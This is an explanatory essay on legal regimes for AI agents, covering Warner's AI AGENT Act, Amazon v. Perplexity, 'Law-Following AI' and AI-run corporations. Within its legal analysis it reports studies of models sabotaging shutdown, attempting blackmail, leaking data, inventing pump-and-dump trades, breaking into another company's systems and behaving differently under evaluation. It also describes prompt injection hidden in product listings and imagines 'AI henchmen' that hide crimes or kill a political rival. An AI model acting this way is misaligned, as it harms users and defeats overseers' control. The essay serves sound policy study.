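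The point at which liability moves is also clearer for cars than for agents, because the government can authorise a particular vehicle to drive itself in defined conditions. The same AI agent may ask for approval before one purchase and complete the next alone, depending on settings the user can change at any time.

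## The AI AGENT Act: a US bill written for consumer agents

British regulators apply general consumer law to AI agents. In the United States, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, has proposed a law specifically for them. His Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act, or AI AGENT Act, would give people a right to use an agent of their choice on large online platforms such as Amazon. In return, the agents would owe their users a duty of loyalty, and the companies behind them would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

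Warner published a discussion draft for comment on 29 June 2026 and introduced the bill, S. 5051, on 21 July. The record of the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) lists him as the only sponsor and shows that the bill went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) described it as pending there in July. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current term ends in early January 2027, it lapses and Warner would have to reintroduce it.

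According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the July bill has four main parts: a user's right to delegate to an agent, a duty on platforms to admit registered agents, duties on the agents, and FTC registration. The June draft, the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), already set out all four in detail.

### Authorisation, records and standards

The draft covers any "custodial user agent", meaning software that a user expressly authorises to deal with a large platform on the user's behalf. The authorisation must be "transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable". For example, a shopper could let an agent reorder household goods without letting it change the delivery address or post reviews. The agent would have no greater right to access the platform than the user has.

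These conditions depend on technology similar to the delegation credentials that identity engineers are designing. Warner's draft gives the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) 180 days from enactment to identify open protocols, or write model standards if none exist. The protocols or standards would cover limited and revocable permissions, checks on an agent's identity and registration, real-time cancellation, and auditable records. The FTC would have the same 180 days to write rules that let platforms verify an agent's requests and let users easily cancel its access.

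Platforms would have to give competing agent providers the documentation for their interfaces within 120 days, two months before NIST has to finish the standards. A platform might build an interface and then have to change it to comply.

Agents would also have to record their actions in real time and show the user these records on request. A user could tell the agent to delete records, but would then have less evidence if they later disputed a purchase.

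### The right to bring an outside agent

The June draft defines a large platform as one that had more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. It covers social media, online shops, personal finance and AI services, so the company behind a popular chatbot might have to admit its competitors' agents too. Each platform would have to maintain an interface for outside agents on "fair, reasonable, and nondiscriminatory terms". If a platform gave its own agent a better connection, it would have to give competing agents an equivalent one. The platform could charge for heavy use, in proportion to its costs and risks.

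In *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, Rutgers law professor Goodman (2026) compares this with the Carterfone decision of 1968, in which the Federal Communications Commission made telephone monopolies let customers attach their own devices to the network. Goodman credits that decision, and later rules letting customers keep their phone numbers when switching carriers, with more choice and innovation. The EU's Digital Markets Act also requires large platforms to open their systems to outsiders, but Goodman notes that it has been difficult to enforce against Meta and Apple. Warner has proposed a similar law for social media since 2019, but Congress has never adopted it.

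A platform could still refuse an agent whose provider had not registered, one that repeatedly facilitated fraud, or one whose user had withdrawn consent. It could also set privacy and security standards, which the FTC would publish. A platform that refused an agent under those standards would have to report its reasons to the FTC and give the provider time, provisionally 14 days, to fix the problem. The platform could continue to block the agent during that time, and the provider could appeal to the FTC.

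### Vetting the companies behind agents

Providers would have to register before their agents used these interfaces. Under Warner's draft, the FTC could let them register by declaring that they meet the requirements (self-attestation). The FTC, or an independent certification body it recognises, would then have up to 180 days to evaluate the registration, and an agent could apparently work in people's accounts during that time before anyone had checked its provider's claims.

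Certification would create a presumption that the provider complies with its duties, but the FTC could rebut it with evidence. To keep certification bodies independent, the draft excludes any body that gets most of its revenue from a single provider or platform. However, this rule would still allow a body funded equally by three large providers, which would have good reason to keep all three satisfied.

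The FTC could remove a provider from the register or seek fines, and each affected user would count as a separate violation. The draft does not give users a right to sue, but they could complain to the FTC, which can ask a court to order refunds when a company breaks this kind of rule.

### The commission in the mug order

The draft turns the common-law duty of loyalty into three prohibitions. An agent may not manage a user's purchases or accounts in a way that benefits the agent to the user's detriment, causes the user reasonably foreseeable harm, or goes against the user's directions or reasonable expectations. It must also act with the care of an "ordinarily prudent person" and may not use the user's data for advertising.

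If the shop owner's agents bought the mugs on a marketplace with more than 50 million US customers, the owner could probably rely on the Act despite buying for a business. *A Framework for America's AI Future* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026) describes the customers the Act is meant to help as individuals or businesses.

The first prohibition does not clearly cover the commission. It applies to benefits to "the custodial user agent", which is the software, but the seller pays the commission to the software's developer, a hidden influence that some scholars call a shadow principal. The gap is probably unintended. Davis Wright Tremaine reads the July bill as imposing duties on agents and "effectively, their providers", including a duty to avoid self-dealing. But the June draft defines the agent and its provider separately, and a developer's lawyer would certainly point this out. Adding "or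 its provider" would solve the problem.

If another seller offered the same mugs at $3.50, the owner would have a better argument under the other two prohibitions. Buying 500 mugs at $4 would cost the owner an extra $250, and few people would expect their agent to pay more so that its developer could earn a commission.

If $4 was the best price available, the owner lost nothing, and no clause in the draft expressly requires the developer to disclose the commission. Common law is stricter, since it generally forbids secret profits even when they cost the principal nothing. But it lets the principal consent to them, whereas the draft's duties could not be waived "by any form of user consent". Providers might therefore be unable to lawfully offer a free agent funded by commissions that sometimes raised prices, even to an owner who knowingly chose one.

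The draft is clearer about the sourcing agent. The shop's agent could not pass the order to another company's agent without the owner's "express, specific, and revocable authorization", and an instruction to buy mugs is not specific enough. If the owner did authorise it, the sourcing agent would owe the same duties as the first agent, and buying 5,000 mugs for $20,000 would plainly go against the owner's directions.

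One bad order might still have few consequences for the developer. The June draft would require providers to take reasonable measures to keep their agents compliant, but it attributes an agent's violations to the provider when those violations form "a pattern or practice". It also has no rule on whether the owner must pay the seller or who owes the owner $18,000. Instead, it would have a group of federal agencies propose ways to prevent harm to businesses and the government from agents' fraud, misuse or "genuine mistake". Davis Wright Tremaine finds that the July bill also does not settle when an agent can legally bind its user or how to divide losses.

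### Amazon v. Perplexity

The right of access would matter most in disputes like the one between Amazon and Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop in a user's Amazon account. Amazon told Perplexity to stop and then sued on 4 November 2025, according to Law360's *Amazon.com Services LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2025). Users had given Comet permission to enter their accounts, but Amazon had forbidden it.

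Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. Both restrict access to computers without permission. Law360 reported that Amazon called Comet "a textbook violation". Amazon had a strong precedent in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). In that case, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a company broke the CFAA by continuing to enter Facebook accounts after Facebook told it to stop, even though the account holders had agreed.

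Perplexity argued that its agent acts no differently from a person who visits Amazon with a web browser, according to Law360's *Court Stays Perplexity AI Agent Injunction After 9th Circuit Order* (2026). It also accused Amazon of trying to suppress a competing product that undermines Amazon's advertising and upselling (law firm Jones Day, 2026).

On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had broken both laws by entering Amazon's systems after the warning and sending private user data to its own servers. She barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon while the case continued and ordered the company to destroy the Amazon data they had obtained. The Ninth Circuit suspended her order within about a week.

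On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit cancelled the order. It was the first federal appeals court to rule on how the CFAA applies to AI agents, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The judges held that the users, not Perplexity, had probably "accessed" Amazon's computers, through their own computers and with the assistant's help. The court described the assistant as "a tool, not a person" (McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users to criminal liability. They wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice" (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*, 2026).

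The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that had joined Mozilla and others in a brief supporting Perplexity, called this the right conclusion both legally and technically. But the court held that Perplexity was not the one entering, not that a user can overrule Amazon's refusal. It expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions under other laws, such as tort. In a footnote, it added that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service with users.

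The law professor Eric Goldman, who commented on the decision alongside McCarthy, therefore asks whether Amazon could sue the users instead. He also expects courts to look more closely at what each agent's provider does, because a closely involved provider may count as the one gaining access. This could matter for agents such as OpenAI's dots, which browse from their own cloud computers. Because no traffic passes through the user's machine, a court might not accept that the user is the one accessing Amazon.

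Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling the tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360. The court left its ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint in the trial court. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 21 September that Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with what its own servers did. If Amazon can prove that the servers did more than the judges believed, it may be able to show that the August ruling doesn't apply, because that ruling was limited to the record before the judges.

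Amazon has also blocked Meta's agent, Muse, from its store. The August ruling does not prevent this, because it limits what Amazon can claim under two hacking laws and does not require Amazon to admit any agent. Under the AI AGENT Act, Amazon could block Muse only for a reason the Act accepts, such as a security threat, and would have to defend that reason to the FTC.

The Act would give Perplexity a right to access platforms through a separate channel for registered agents if it registered and accepted the duties of loyalty and care. As Davis Wright Tremaine points out, however, the bill does not address agents that control a user's browser and deal with a platform as if they were the user. The courts would still decide whether Comet could keep working this way.

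### Security risks from forced access

In Davis Wright Tremaine's analysis, the lawyers Katherine Sheriff and Christopher Savage ask how far compulsory access would give attackers new ways into a platform. OpenAI's agents had already broken into another company's systems during a test, which OpenAI disclosed on the day Warner introduced the bill. Sheriff and Savage also warn of prompt injection, in which a model treats text it reads as an instruction from its user. A dishonest seller could hide a message in a product listing that tells agents to buy ten of an item or reveal the user's address. Registration would not prevent this, because an attacker can trick an honest company's agent too.

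Warner responds that a system that can validate trustworthy agents "increases the safety and security of users and online platforms alike" (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner Unveils Discussion Draft of Legislation to Create Innovative Market*, 2026). This is convincing for impostors and fraudulent providers, since a platform could check who provides an agent and whom it acts for. It is much weaker against prompt injection, for which the platform would have to rely on its own security standards and on limits to what each agent may do.

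When security and access conflict, the draft mostly favours the platform. The platform can keep an agent out while its provider fixes a security problem, and the FTC can reverse a refusal only if it was arbitrary, capricious or unsupported by the information the platform submitted. This reduces the danger to users but gives Amazon some latitude to exclude a competitor on security grounds.

### The cost for small developers

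A two-person start-up would have the same duties as Google. It would have to register, secure its users' data, keep real-time records and probably pay for certification if it wanted the presumption of compliance. The June draft's definition of a provider even includes a person who runs an agent only for their own use, so a hobbyist would have to register with a federal agency before using a platform's interface.

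The limits on data could also hurt small companies more than large ones. Davis Wright Tremaine expects the limits to push providers away from advertising and toward subscriptions or flat fees. Google could subsidise a free agent from its other businesses, but a start-up would have to persuade people to pay.

Warner's office argues that the Act would let start-ups "compete on equal terms with the biggest tech companies". There is a good case for this, because a shopping agent loses much of its value if Amazon blocks it, and registering by self-attestation could cost very little in comparison. But the cost of complying depends on rules that the FTC has yet to write and on each platform's security standards. If 30 platforms each set their own standards, a start-up could spend more on meeting them than on registration.

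### How anyone would judge loyalty

Goodman doubts that agents can reliably identify their users' interests, or that anyone can check whether the agents acted on those interests. Shoppers care about price, quality, status, ethics and taste, which often conflict. Goodman warns that a plausible but mistaken inference about what a shopper wants will be hard to distinguish from self-dealing. Kolt's inclusivity principle has the same problem. The agent's records would list its purchases but might not reliably show the reasons for them.

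Warner's office replies that an agent with access to someone's email, shopping accounts and credit cards must behave "in a fiduciary-like manner". That explains why users need protection, but not how a regulator would recognise disloyalty. The certification bodies could specify some of this, since the draft requires them to publish standards of conduct. Goodman also accepts that a law can be ahead of the technology if institutions can push developers to catch up.

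Bias is also easier to show across many purchases than in one. If an agent chose brands that pay its provider a commission in 70% of 10,000 purchases, and price, quality and users' stated preferences explained only 40%, the FTC would have good evidence of bias without knowing the agent's reasons for any single choice. The draft's focus on a pattern of violations suits this kind of evidence, but it does little for a user whose agent makes one expensive mistake.

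Goodman is also concerned about the FTC's independence. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to dismiss the heads of independent agencies. Control over the register of agents with a right to enter the largest platforms would give a less independent FTC considerable power over AI companies. Outside certification bodies would provide some distance from politics, but the FTC would choose which ones to recognise.

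### What the bill adds to consumer law

Some of the bill overlaps with the FTC's existing powers. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices, so it could already pursue a developer that advertised an impartial shopping agent but secretly steered users to sellers that paid commissions.

The bill would go further than existing consumer law in three ways. The duty of loyalty would apply even if the developer had promised nothing, and the developer's terms of service could not remove it. The FTC could seek fines for a first violation, which it generally cannot do for an unfair or deceptive practice unless the company broke a specific rule. The bill would also give people a right to bring their own agent to a platform, while existing consumer law gives them no general right to do so.

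Warner also defends acting early, arguing in *On the Senate Floor, Warner Unveils Comprehensive AI Agenda* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026) that Congress waited until social media's problems were obvious before it considered rules, and should not repeat the mistake. The June draft keeps existing federal privacy and antitrust law in force and overrides state law only where it is inconsistent with the bill. California's AB 316, which bars the defence that an AI acted autonomously, would therefore probably survive.

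## Law-Following AI: legal duties placed on the agent itself

Warner's June draft places its duties on the software, although he probably meant the company behind it. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, *Fordham Law Review*, 2025) proposes intentionally placing legal duties on AI agents themselves. It argues that developers should design agents for high-stakes roles, above all in government, to refuse illegal actions even when the principal orders them. The article concerns agents that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer.

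A human agent only has to obey lawful instructions. An employee told to forge an invoice may refuse, and is personally liable if they comply. Agency law can assume this because every human agent already has legal duties of their own. An AI agent has none, so nothing stops it from following an illegal instruction unless a developer has built in a safeguard.

### AI henchmen

O'Keefe and colleagues use the term "AI henchman" for an agent that is loyal to its principal and treats the law only as a risk. A henchman would break the law whenever its principal stood to gain more than they risked. Otherwise it would obey, just as a smuggler with drugs in the car keeps to the speed limit because a speeding ticket could lead to the loss of the whole shipment. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the henchman to the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes's "bad man", who cares about the law only for its material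 consequences.

Human accomplices fear prison and may testify against their boss in exchange for a shorter sentence. An AI henchman, an agent willing to break the law for its principal, would gain nothing from such a deal, and its owner could erase its memory. It might even hide its crimes from its principal, who could then truthfully deny knowing about them. "Law-Following AI" expects henchmen to sell well if nobody restricts them, because an agent that refuses illegal shortcuts is less useful to the person paying for it. Many otherwise honest shop owners might not object to an agent that posted a few fake reviews.

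"Law-Following AI" is most concerned with governments' use of AI agents. In one scenario, set in 2032, a president orders military AI agents to kill an election rival, and the agents hack the rival's self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge. Human soldiers might have refused the order. Aspiring dictators have always needed soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, and "AI henchmen" would reduce that need.

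In another scenario, a prison warden forges a doctor's note to stop a disrespectful prisoner's medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue a human warden under a federal civil rights statute, and the state will probably pay the damages. If an AI agent ran the prison and did the same, the prisoner could not sue the agent, because it is not a person under the statute. The state is immune, and the medical staff relied on a false note. The prisoner could sue the official who put the agent in charge, but would have to prove that the official was indifferent to the danger. Because liability after the event is a weak safeguard in government, *Law-Following AI* argues that the agents themselves should refuse to break the law.

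### Duties without legal personhood

O'Keefe and colleagues point out that a legal person's rights and duties can be separated, since the law protects young children while expecting much less of them than of adults. They propose making AI agents "legal actors", which would owe duties and whose actions would legally count as their own, but which would not need rights. Legislators could adopt this without deciding whether software should own property or go to court.

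"Law-Following AI" makes a practical argument for placing legal duties on agents. Nobody blames a knife for a stabbing, but if a knife could detect an attempted murder and retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so. Earlier scholars assumed that programmers would have to translate each law into code, but language models can read statutes and court decisions as written, so an agent could look up the law that applies to a task and reason about it.

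Many laws are hard to apply to AI agents because they depend on a person's state of mind. Fraud, for example, generally requires knowing that a statement is false or not caring whether it is true. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that courts could infer an agent's "knowledge" or "intent" from outward evidence, as they do with people. This evidence might include the agent's instructions, the information it received and its written reasoning, though the reasoning is not always reliable.

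Legislators could instead remove the mental element, for example by forbidding agents to make false statements to obtain someone's property. Such a rule would be easier to test but stricter than the law for humans, since an agent that repeated a supplier's false claim in good faith would break it. *Law-Following AI* therefore also suggests asking whether a reasonable person with the same information would have expected the harm.

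### Which laws, and what to do when they are unclear

O'Keefe and colleagues give priority to the core of criminal law, constitutional law and basic tort law, and would let agents take some legal risks rather than obey every law perfectly. This list would not help much with the mug order, because buying 5,000 mugs instead of 500 is a mistake, not a crime. It would help with the hidden commission only if it also included the duty of loyalty from agency law.

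When the law is unclear, an agent could rely on its own interpretation, but it might reach an eccentric conclusion and act on it in thousands of cases. It could instead predict what a court would decide, as American federal judges do when they apply state law that the state's highest court has not settled. The agent would have to exclude from its prediction any influence it could have on the result, such as bribing a judge or hiding evidence. Prediction also works badly for rules that rarely reach a court, including many that bind the president. An agent could consult a human lawyer in hard cases, but frequent consultation would make it slow and expensive.

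"Law-Following AI" is mainly about American law, but an agent that works across borders has to determine which country's law applies. Canada allows licensed shops to sell cannabis, while Singapore punishes the trade severely. If an agent handled a Canadian shop's orders from a data centre in Singapore and always obeyed the stricter country, the shop could not use it. Courts have rules for choosing between legal systems, but those rules also differ from country to country. The problem is smaller if agents have to follow only a short list of laws, such as those against murder and fraud, which almost every country has.

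Law-following agents could also give judges too much power. If every agent follows court rulings closely, one trial judge's unusual reading of a statute could change the behaviour of millions of agents at once. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that panels of judges, chosen at random from around the country, could decide such disputes. This would reduce the influence of any one judge's unusual views, but the courts as a whole would still have more power than before, and politicians would have more reason to put pressure on them.

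The problem is harder with presidents, because their interpretation of the law normally binds the rest of the executive branch. If military agents had to accept it, a president could declare the attack on the campaign bus lawful and they would carry it out. If they could reject it, software would be overruling an elected official. *Law-Following AI* leaves this question open. A possible compromise is for agents to refuse only plainly illegal orders, roughly the standard for soldiers, and to refer doubtful ones to a human lawyer or a court.

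### How to enforce the duty

Legislators could regulate the people who develop, possess, deploy or use an agent, either before or after it causes harm. After harm occurs, courts could treat deploying a henchman as negligence and award extra damages against a reckless developer. Congress could also let people sue the federal government for harm its henchmen cause. O'Keefe and colleagues doubt that these remedies would be enough in high-stakes roles, because illegal acts by a capable agent may be hard to detect and the government is often immune from lawsuits.

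For those roles, "Law-Following AI" proposes making obedience to the law a condition of deployment. An agent would need a minimum score on a test of whether it follows the law before a government department could use it. The paper is more tentative about private companies, because an approval system could slow innovation and restrict people's freedom to use AI. A milder rule would require developers to disclose which laws their agents are instructed to follow and how well the agents did in tests.

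The law could also cancel the results of an agent's illegal behaviour. If an agent tricked someone into a bad contract, that person could withdraw from it, and Congress could declare an official act void if the agent behind it had never passed the law-following test. *Law-Following AI* even suggests computer chips that would run only certified agents.

Conditional deployment depends on a test that no one has developed yet. Even a good test might mislead, because agents may change their behaviour during evaluations, as the cyber agencies that advised caution in May warned.

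### Whether current models obey legal limits

Some developers already tell their models to obey the law. O'Keefe and colleagues cite OpenAI's Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, which includes the instruction to "comply with applicable laws". But they say it is unclear how well the models do so.

Knowing the law is probably the smaller problem. *Law-Following AI* cites tests in which GPT-4 applied legal rules correctly 82.2% of the time but recalled them correctly only 59.2%. That model dates from 2023, and its successors are far more capable and can look up the rules.

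Evidence on obedience is less reassuring. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) collects several experiments from 2025. In one, by David Byrd, AI agents trained to trade shares developed "pump-and-dump" strategies without being asked to, pushing up a share's price in order to sell at the top. In another, by Aengus Lynch and colleagues, leading models sometimes attempted blackmail or leaked sensitive information in simulations where their goals conflicted.

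Both experiments show that models can take seriously illegal actions that no user requested, so a written instruction to obey the law is not enough to satisfy O'Keefe and colleagues' proposal. Neither experiment measures how often agents break the law in ordinary work, and Lynch and colleagues designed their simulations to create conflicts.

### Obeying the law and obeying a person

Microsoft has concentrated on human control. On 14 September 2026 it published a draft of Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for the company's in-house models (Gibson, 2026, *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*). The 37-page draft should guide development from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Mustafa Suleyman, who proposed the $1 million test that Kolt uses and now runs Microsoft AI, described the code as a constitution of sorts for future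 models (Reuters, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*).

According to Revell, the draft is meant to keep people in meaningful control of the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. That aim implies that a model should stop when a person tells it to, even if its task is unfinished. The draft may still change, since Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI in practice* (2026) announced a public consultation on it.

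Obeying the law and accepting human control usually lead to the same behaviour. If a shop owner orders a law-following agent to post fake reviews, the agent refuses, but the owner can still shut it down.

However, human control protects people from the software but not from whoever controls it, and obedience to the law provides that protection. An agent that put human control above the law would have steered the bus off the bridge.

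Following the law and human control also conflict when the law requires an action and a person forbids it. Suppose a bank's agent is preparing a legally required report on suspicious payments, and a manager who took part in the payments orders it to stop. A strictly law-following agent would file the report anyway, whereas one that put human control first would stop.

One solution is to limit the agent's duties to refusing illegal actions. The agent would then stop, and the bank would still have the duty to file. This fits O'Keefe and colleagues' proposal, which is mostly about refusals, although the manager might get away with the crime. The alternative is riskier, because it would let an agent ignore an order to stop whenever it concluded that the law justified doing so. In a 2025 Palisade Research study that Arbel and colleagues cite, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its shutdown mechanism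 in 79 of 100 initial runs.

### Unjust laws

An agent that rigorously follows the law in a dictatorship helps the dictator. Human officials sometimes ignore a cruel law or warn the people it targets, but a law-following agent would do neither. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal supports the rule of law in a republic but could be used for repression in an autocracy. They also accept that legal systems need some disobedience to develop.

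*Law-Following AI* argues that having agents follow the law is more legitimate than the likely alternative, having them follow values chosen by their developers. It cites the 2024 dispute over Google's Gemini, which produced pictures of racially diverse German soldiers from 1943 because Google had tried to make its images more varied. Elected legislatures make laws in public and courts settle disputes about what they mean, while ethics has no such procedure. The paper does not say that law should be the only constraint, and it leaves room for agents to reason about morality.

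This is a good argument for preferring a democratic legislature to a company's staff, but it does not apply to people who cannot vote their government out. Limiting the duty to refusals would help them a little, because agents would not have to report dissidents to the police. Agents would still refuse to help organise a banned protest.

### Why it is hard to count AIs

Arbel and colleagues go further than O'Keefe and colleagues, arguing that some penalties should fall on AI agents themselves. They compare current law to a legal system that could punish only Walmart when one of its employees went on a killing spree. Walmart may have hired carelessly, but often only the employee could have prevented the crime. Similarly, a careful user may be unable to predict or monitor what an AI agent does.

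To penalise an AI agent, a court first has to identify it. Suppose a company uses an agent to resell concert tickets. On Monday the company copies the agent, including its whole memory, to make agents A and B. On Tuesday B tells a customer that a worthless ticket is valid. On Wednesday the company merges both memories into a new agent, C, and deletes A and B. Half of C's recent memory comes from an agent that did nothing wrong. Millions of other agents run on the same model, so restricting the model would punish people who have no connection to the ticket company.

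Arbel and colleagues divide the problem into "thin" and "thick" identity. Thin identity connects each action to a human who may be responsible for it. This is easy in the ticket example, because one company ran all three agents. It is much harder when dozens of agents from different companies work on a task together and most no longer exist by the time anyone investigates. Thick identity means sorting the AIs themselves into lasting units with consistent goals, so that a penalty affects whichever unit caused the harm.

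A thought experiment about identical twins, Anna and Betty, shows why deterrence depends on goals. If Anna always gets the blame and Betty does not care about her, punishment will never deter Betty. If the twins are content as long as either of them succeeds, punishing one is useless and a court has to punish both. Two copies of an AI agent could have goals like the twins' in either case.

The Palisade study suggests that wording about identity can affect behaviour. o3 resisted shutdown less when its instructions referred to "the machine" instead of "yourself". Models that already resisted did so more often when researchers told them the computer held their only copy.

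### Companies run by AI

Arbel and colleagues' solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a legal person that could own property, make contracts and sue or be sued. AIs would run it, but publicly identified humans would own it. An AI manager would hold a secret digital key, and any action signed with the key would legally be the A-corp's own. The manager could pass narrower permissions to other AIs, as with delegation credentials, and banks and sellers would check those permissions against a public registry.

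This provides thin identity directly, because each signature can be traced to an A-corp and the registry identifies its owners. Thick identity is supposed to develop from competition. AIs need money and computing power to do anything, and A-corps would hold both, so a manager would avoid giving much power to an AI with different goals. In one example, one copy of Anthropic's Claude has to book a flight to Istanbul and another a flight to Copenhagen. If the Istanbul copy runs the A-corp, it might let the other look up the price of a car to the airport but not spend freely. A-corps that share power carelessly would run out of money. Those that survive should behave like single agents, and a court could fine one without knowing how many AIs it contains. In the ticket example, the A-corp would be liable for the false statement however often it copied or merged its agents.

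Competition may not be such a reliable check. Human companies face the same pressure and still employ managers who steal from them. Bankruptcy also removes a badly run A-corp only after it has caused harm, and by then it may have nothing left to pay its victims.

Too few people would probably use A-corps voluntarily. A person hit by an AI-driven car never chose to deal with it, and money launderers prefer not to know whom they are dealing with. The proposal would therefore eventually require agents to present A-corp credentials for important transactions, and businesses that failed to check them could share liability for any resulting harm. Wyoming and Tennessee already recognise some organisations governed by software, so the legal form would not be entirely new.

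### Whether personhood would shield the people behind an agent

Air Canada tried to avoid liability by arguing that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and legal personhood could make that argument succeed. Desai and Riedl reject personhood and want responsibility to stay with people and companies. The law professor Lynn LoPucki has argued for banning businesses run by algorithms, mainly because criminals would find them useful.

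O'Keefe and colleagues largely avoid the problem. Their legal actor needs no property of its own, and the people who build or use it have a separate duty to make sure it follows the law. Arbel and colleagues' A-corps are more vulnerable to the objection because their owners would have limited liability, so they could normally lose only what they had invested.

Suppose the shop owner in the mug order puts $3,000 into an A-corp for the shop's agent. The agent mistakenly gives the sourcing agent permission to spend $20,000, and the sourcing agent orders 5,000 mugs on credit. The permission is valid, so the A-corp owes the seller $20,000. It can pay only $3,000, so the seller loses the other $17,000 unless it can take the mugs back. A careful seller would check the A-corp's finances or ask for payment in advance, but the neighbour whose flat flooded because three agents mismanaged the heating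 could do neither.

Arbel and colleagues reply that courts can already make owners pay when they underfund a company, mix its money with their own, or use it to hide fraud. People who order an illegal act or carelessly build a dangerous AI would also remain liable. If this proved insufficient, legislators could remove limited liability from A-corps. These are reasonable safeguards, but making owners pay requires the victim to win a difficult lawsuit. Compulsory insurance or a minimum amount of capital would protect strangers better.

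### Whether a penalty can deter software

Kolt doubts that fines would deter software, because software values neither money nor freedom. Arbel and colleagues answer that software can be deterred without valuing either. An agent managing a warehouse needs money for stock and computing power, so a fine makes its task harder whether or not it feels anything. They have built an online simulation in which language models change their behaviour as the legal penalties change. This is useful evidence that models take a penalty into account when told about it, but a real agent would also have to expect the penalty without being told.

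The reply works best for agents that run for years. If an agent's only task is to sell 200 tickets by Friday, a fine the following spring comes too late to interfere with it. The threat of losing everything could also lead an agent to hide its assets or resist shutdown. Arbel and colleagues expect the opposite, because A-corps would give AIs a legal way to acquire resources and therefore more to lose by breaking the law.

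Arbel and colleagues say that A-corps would generally obey the law even if none of the AIs running them cared about it, because breaking it would be too expensive. Even if penalties work as they hope, an A-corp could be what O'Keefe and colleagues call a henchman. Breaking the law would also sometimes be cheap, because an A-corp might not have enough money to pay the fine. If a fraud earns $5,000 and the authorities catch one in ten such frauds, the fine has to exceed $50,000 before the fraud stops being worthwhile. An A-corp with $3,000 in the bank could not pay that.

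## The objection that agents are software, not legal agents

Arbel and colleagues propose fining companies that AIs run, but a fine deters such a company only if software responds to fines. Deven Desai, who teaches business law and ethics at Georgia Tech, and Mark Riedl, a computer scientist there, would not rely on that. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (*Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, 2026), they argue that engineering can control AI agents better than legal rules designed for people can.

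### The argument

Desai and Riedl do not reject agency law altogether. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Agency law shows what can go wrong when one person acts for another. The agent may exceed its authority or serve someone else's interests, and the other side may not know whom it is dealing with.
2. The law discourages human agents from doing these things by making them pay damages, lose their pay or, in some cases, face prosecution.
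3. Software does not fear any of this. It also cannot agree to act for someone, as agency law requires.
4. Engineers can restrict software more tightly than an employer can restrict an employee.
5. Developers should therefore treat agency law as a list of problems and solve them with engineering.

The rule on hidden principals shows how much the law relies on fear of consequences. If a buyer orders stock for someone else without saying so, the buyer is personally bound by the contract, because the supplier could assess only the buyer's finances. This gives human buyers a good reason to name the principal, but not AI agents, which have no money to lose. However, a supplier can set its server to reject every order that does not identify who is paying.

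The claim about engineering is the easiest to overstate, because an AI agent combines ordinary software with a language model, which does not follow fixed rules. The claim is strong where ordinary software enforces a limit. For example, software can record each payment automatically, whereas an employee who must report every purchase can lie. The claim is weaker where the limit depends on how the model behaves.

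### Zittrain's warning

Desai and Riedl were partly answering Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor who published "We Need to Control AI Agents Now" in *The Atlantic* in July 2024. The Berkman Klein Center's *Controlling AI Agents* (2024) quotes him comparing agents to dials that run from 0 to 11, with higher settings meaning more agentic AI.

In one of Zittrain's examples, a student asks an agent for help coping with a boring class, and the agent calls in a bomb threat. In another, an agent joins an online fan forum and slips a political agenda into the conversation. The podcast *Jonathan Zittrain on Controlling AI Agents* (Zittrain, Frazier and Patja, 2024) gives a further example, in which a pizza order becomes an order for a thousand pizzas. Zittrain wants agents to carry labels similar to licence plates.

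Desai and Riedl reply that an agent can do little online without other companies' cooperation. To make the bomb threat, the agent would need a model that did not refuse and a phone service that accepted its request. The best-known commercial phone services require an account, which helps the company trace abuse. A shop can also turn down an order, and a bank can decline the payment.

This reply works best against the most extreme examples. A bank might stop a $15,000 payment for a thousand pizzas, but it would probably let through a $600 payment for 40 pizzas that nobody wanted. The two sides are closer on labels than they appear, because Desai and Riedl also want agents to disclose that they are AI, so that a restaurant or hotel can decide whether to deal with them. They doubt that a law requiring disclosure would pass, and they expect bad actors to ignore one.

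Desai and Riedl also object to the language of the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, who call AI programs "risky agents" and want the law to treat them as intending the foreseeable results of their actions. They say this language encourages readers to credit software with human abilities. If courts did the same, companies could more easily blame the software, as Air Canada did. But Desai and Riedl concede that Ayres and Balkin deny that software has intentions and want to hold the people who use it responsible, so the disagreement is mostly about wording.

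### How an API limits a purchase

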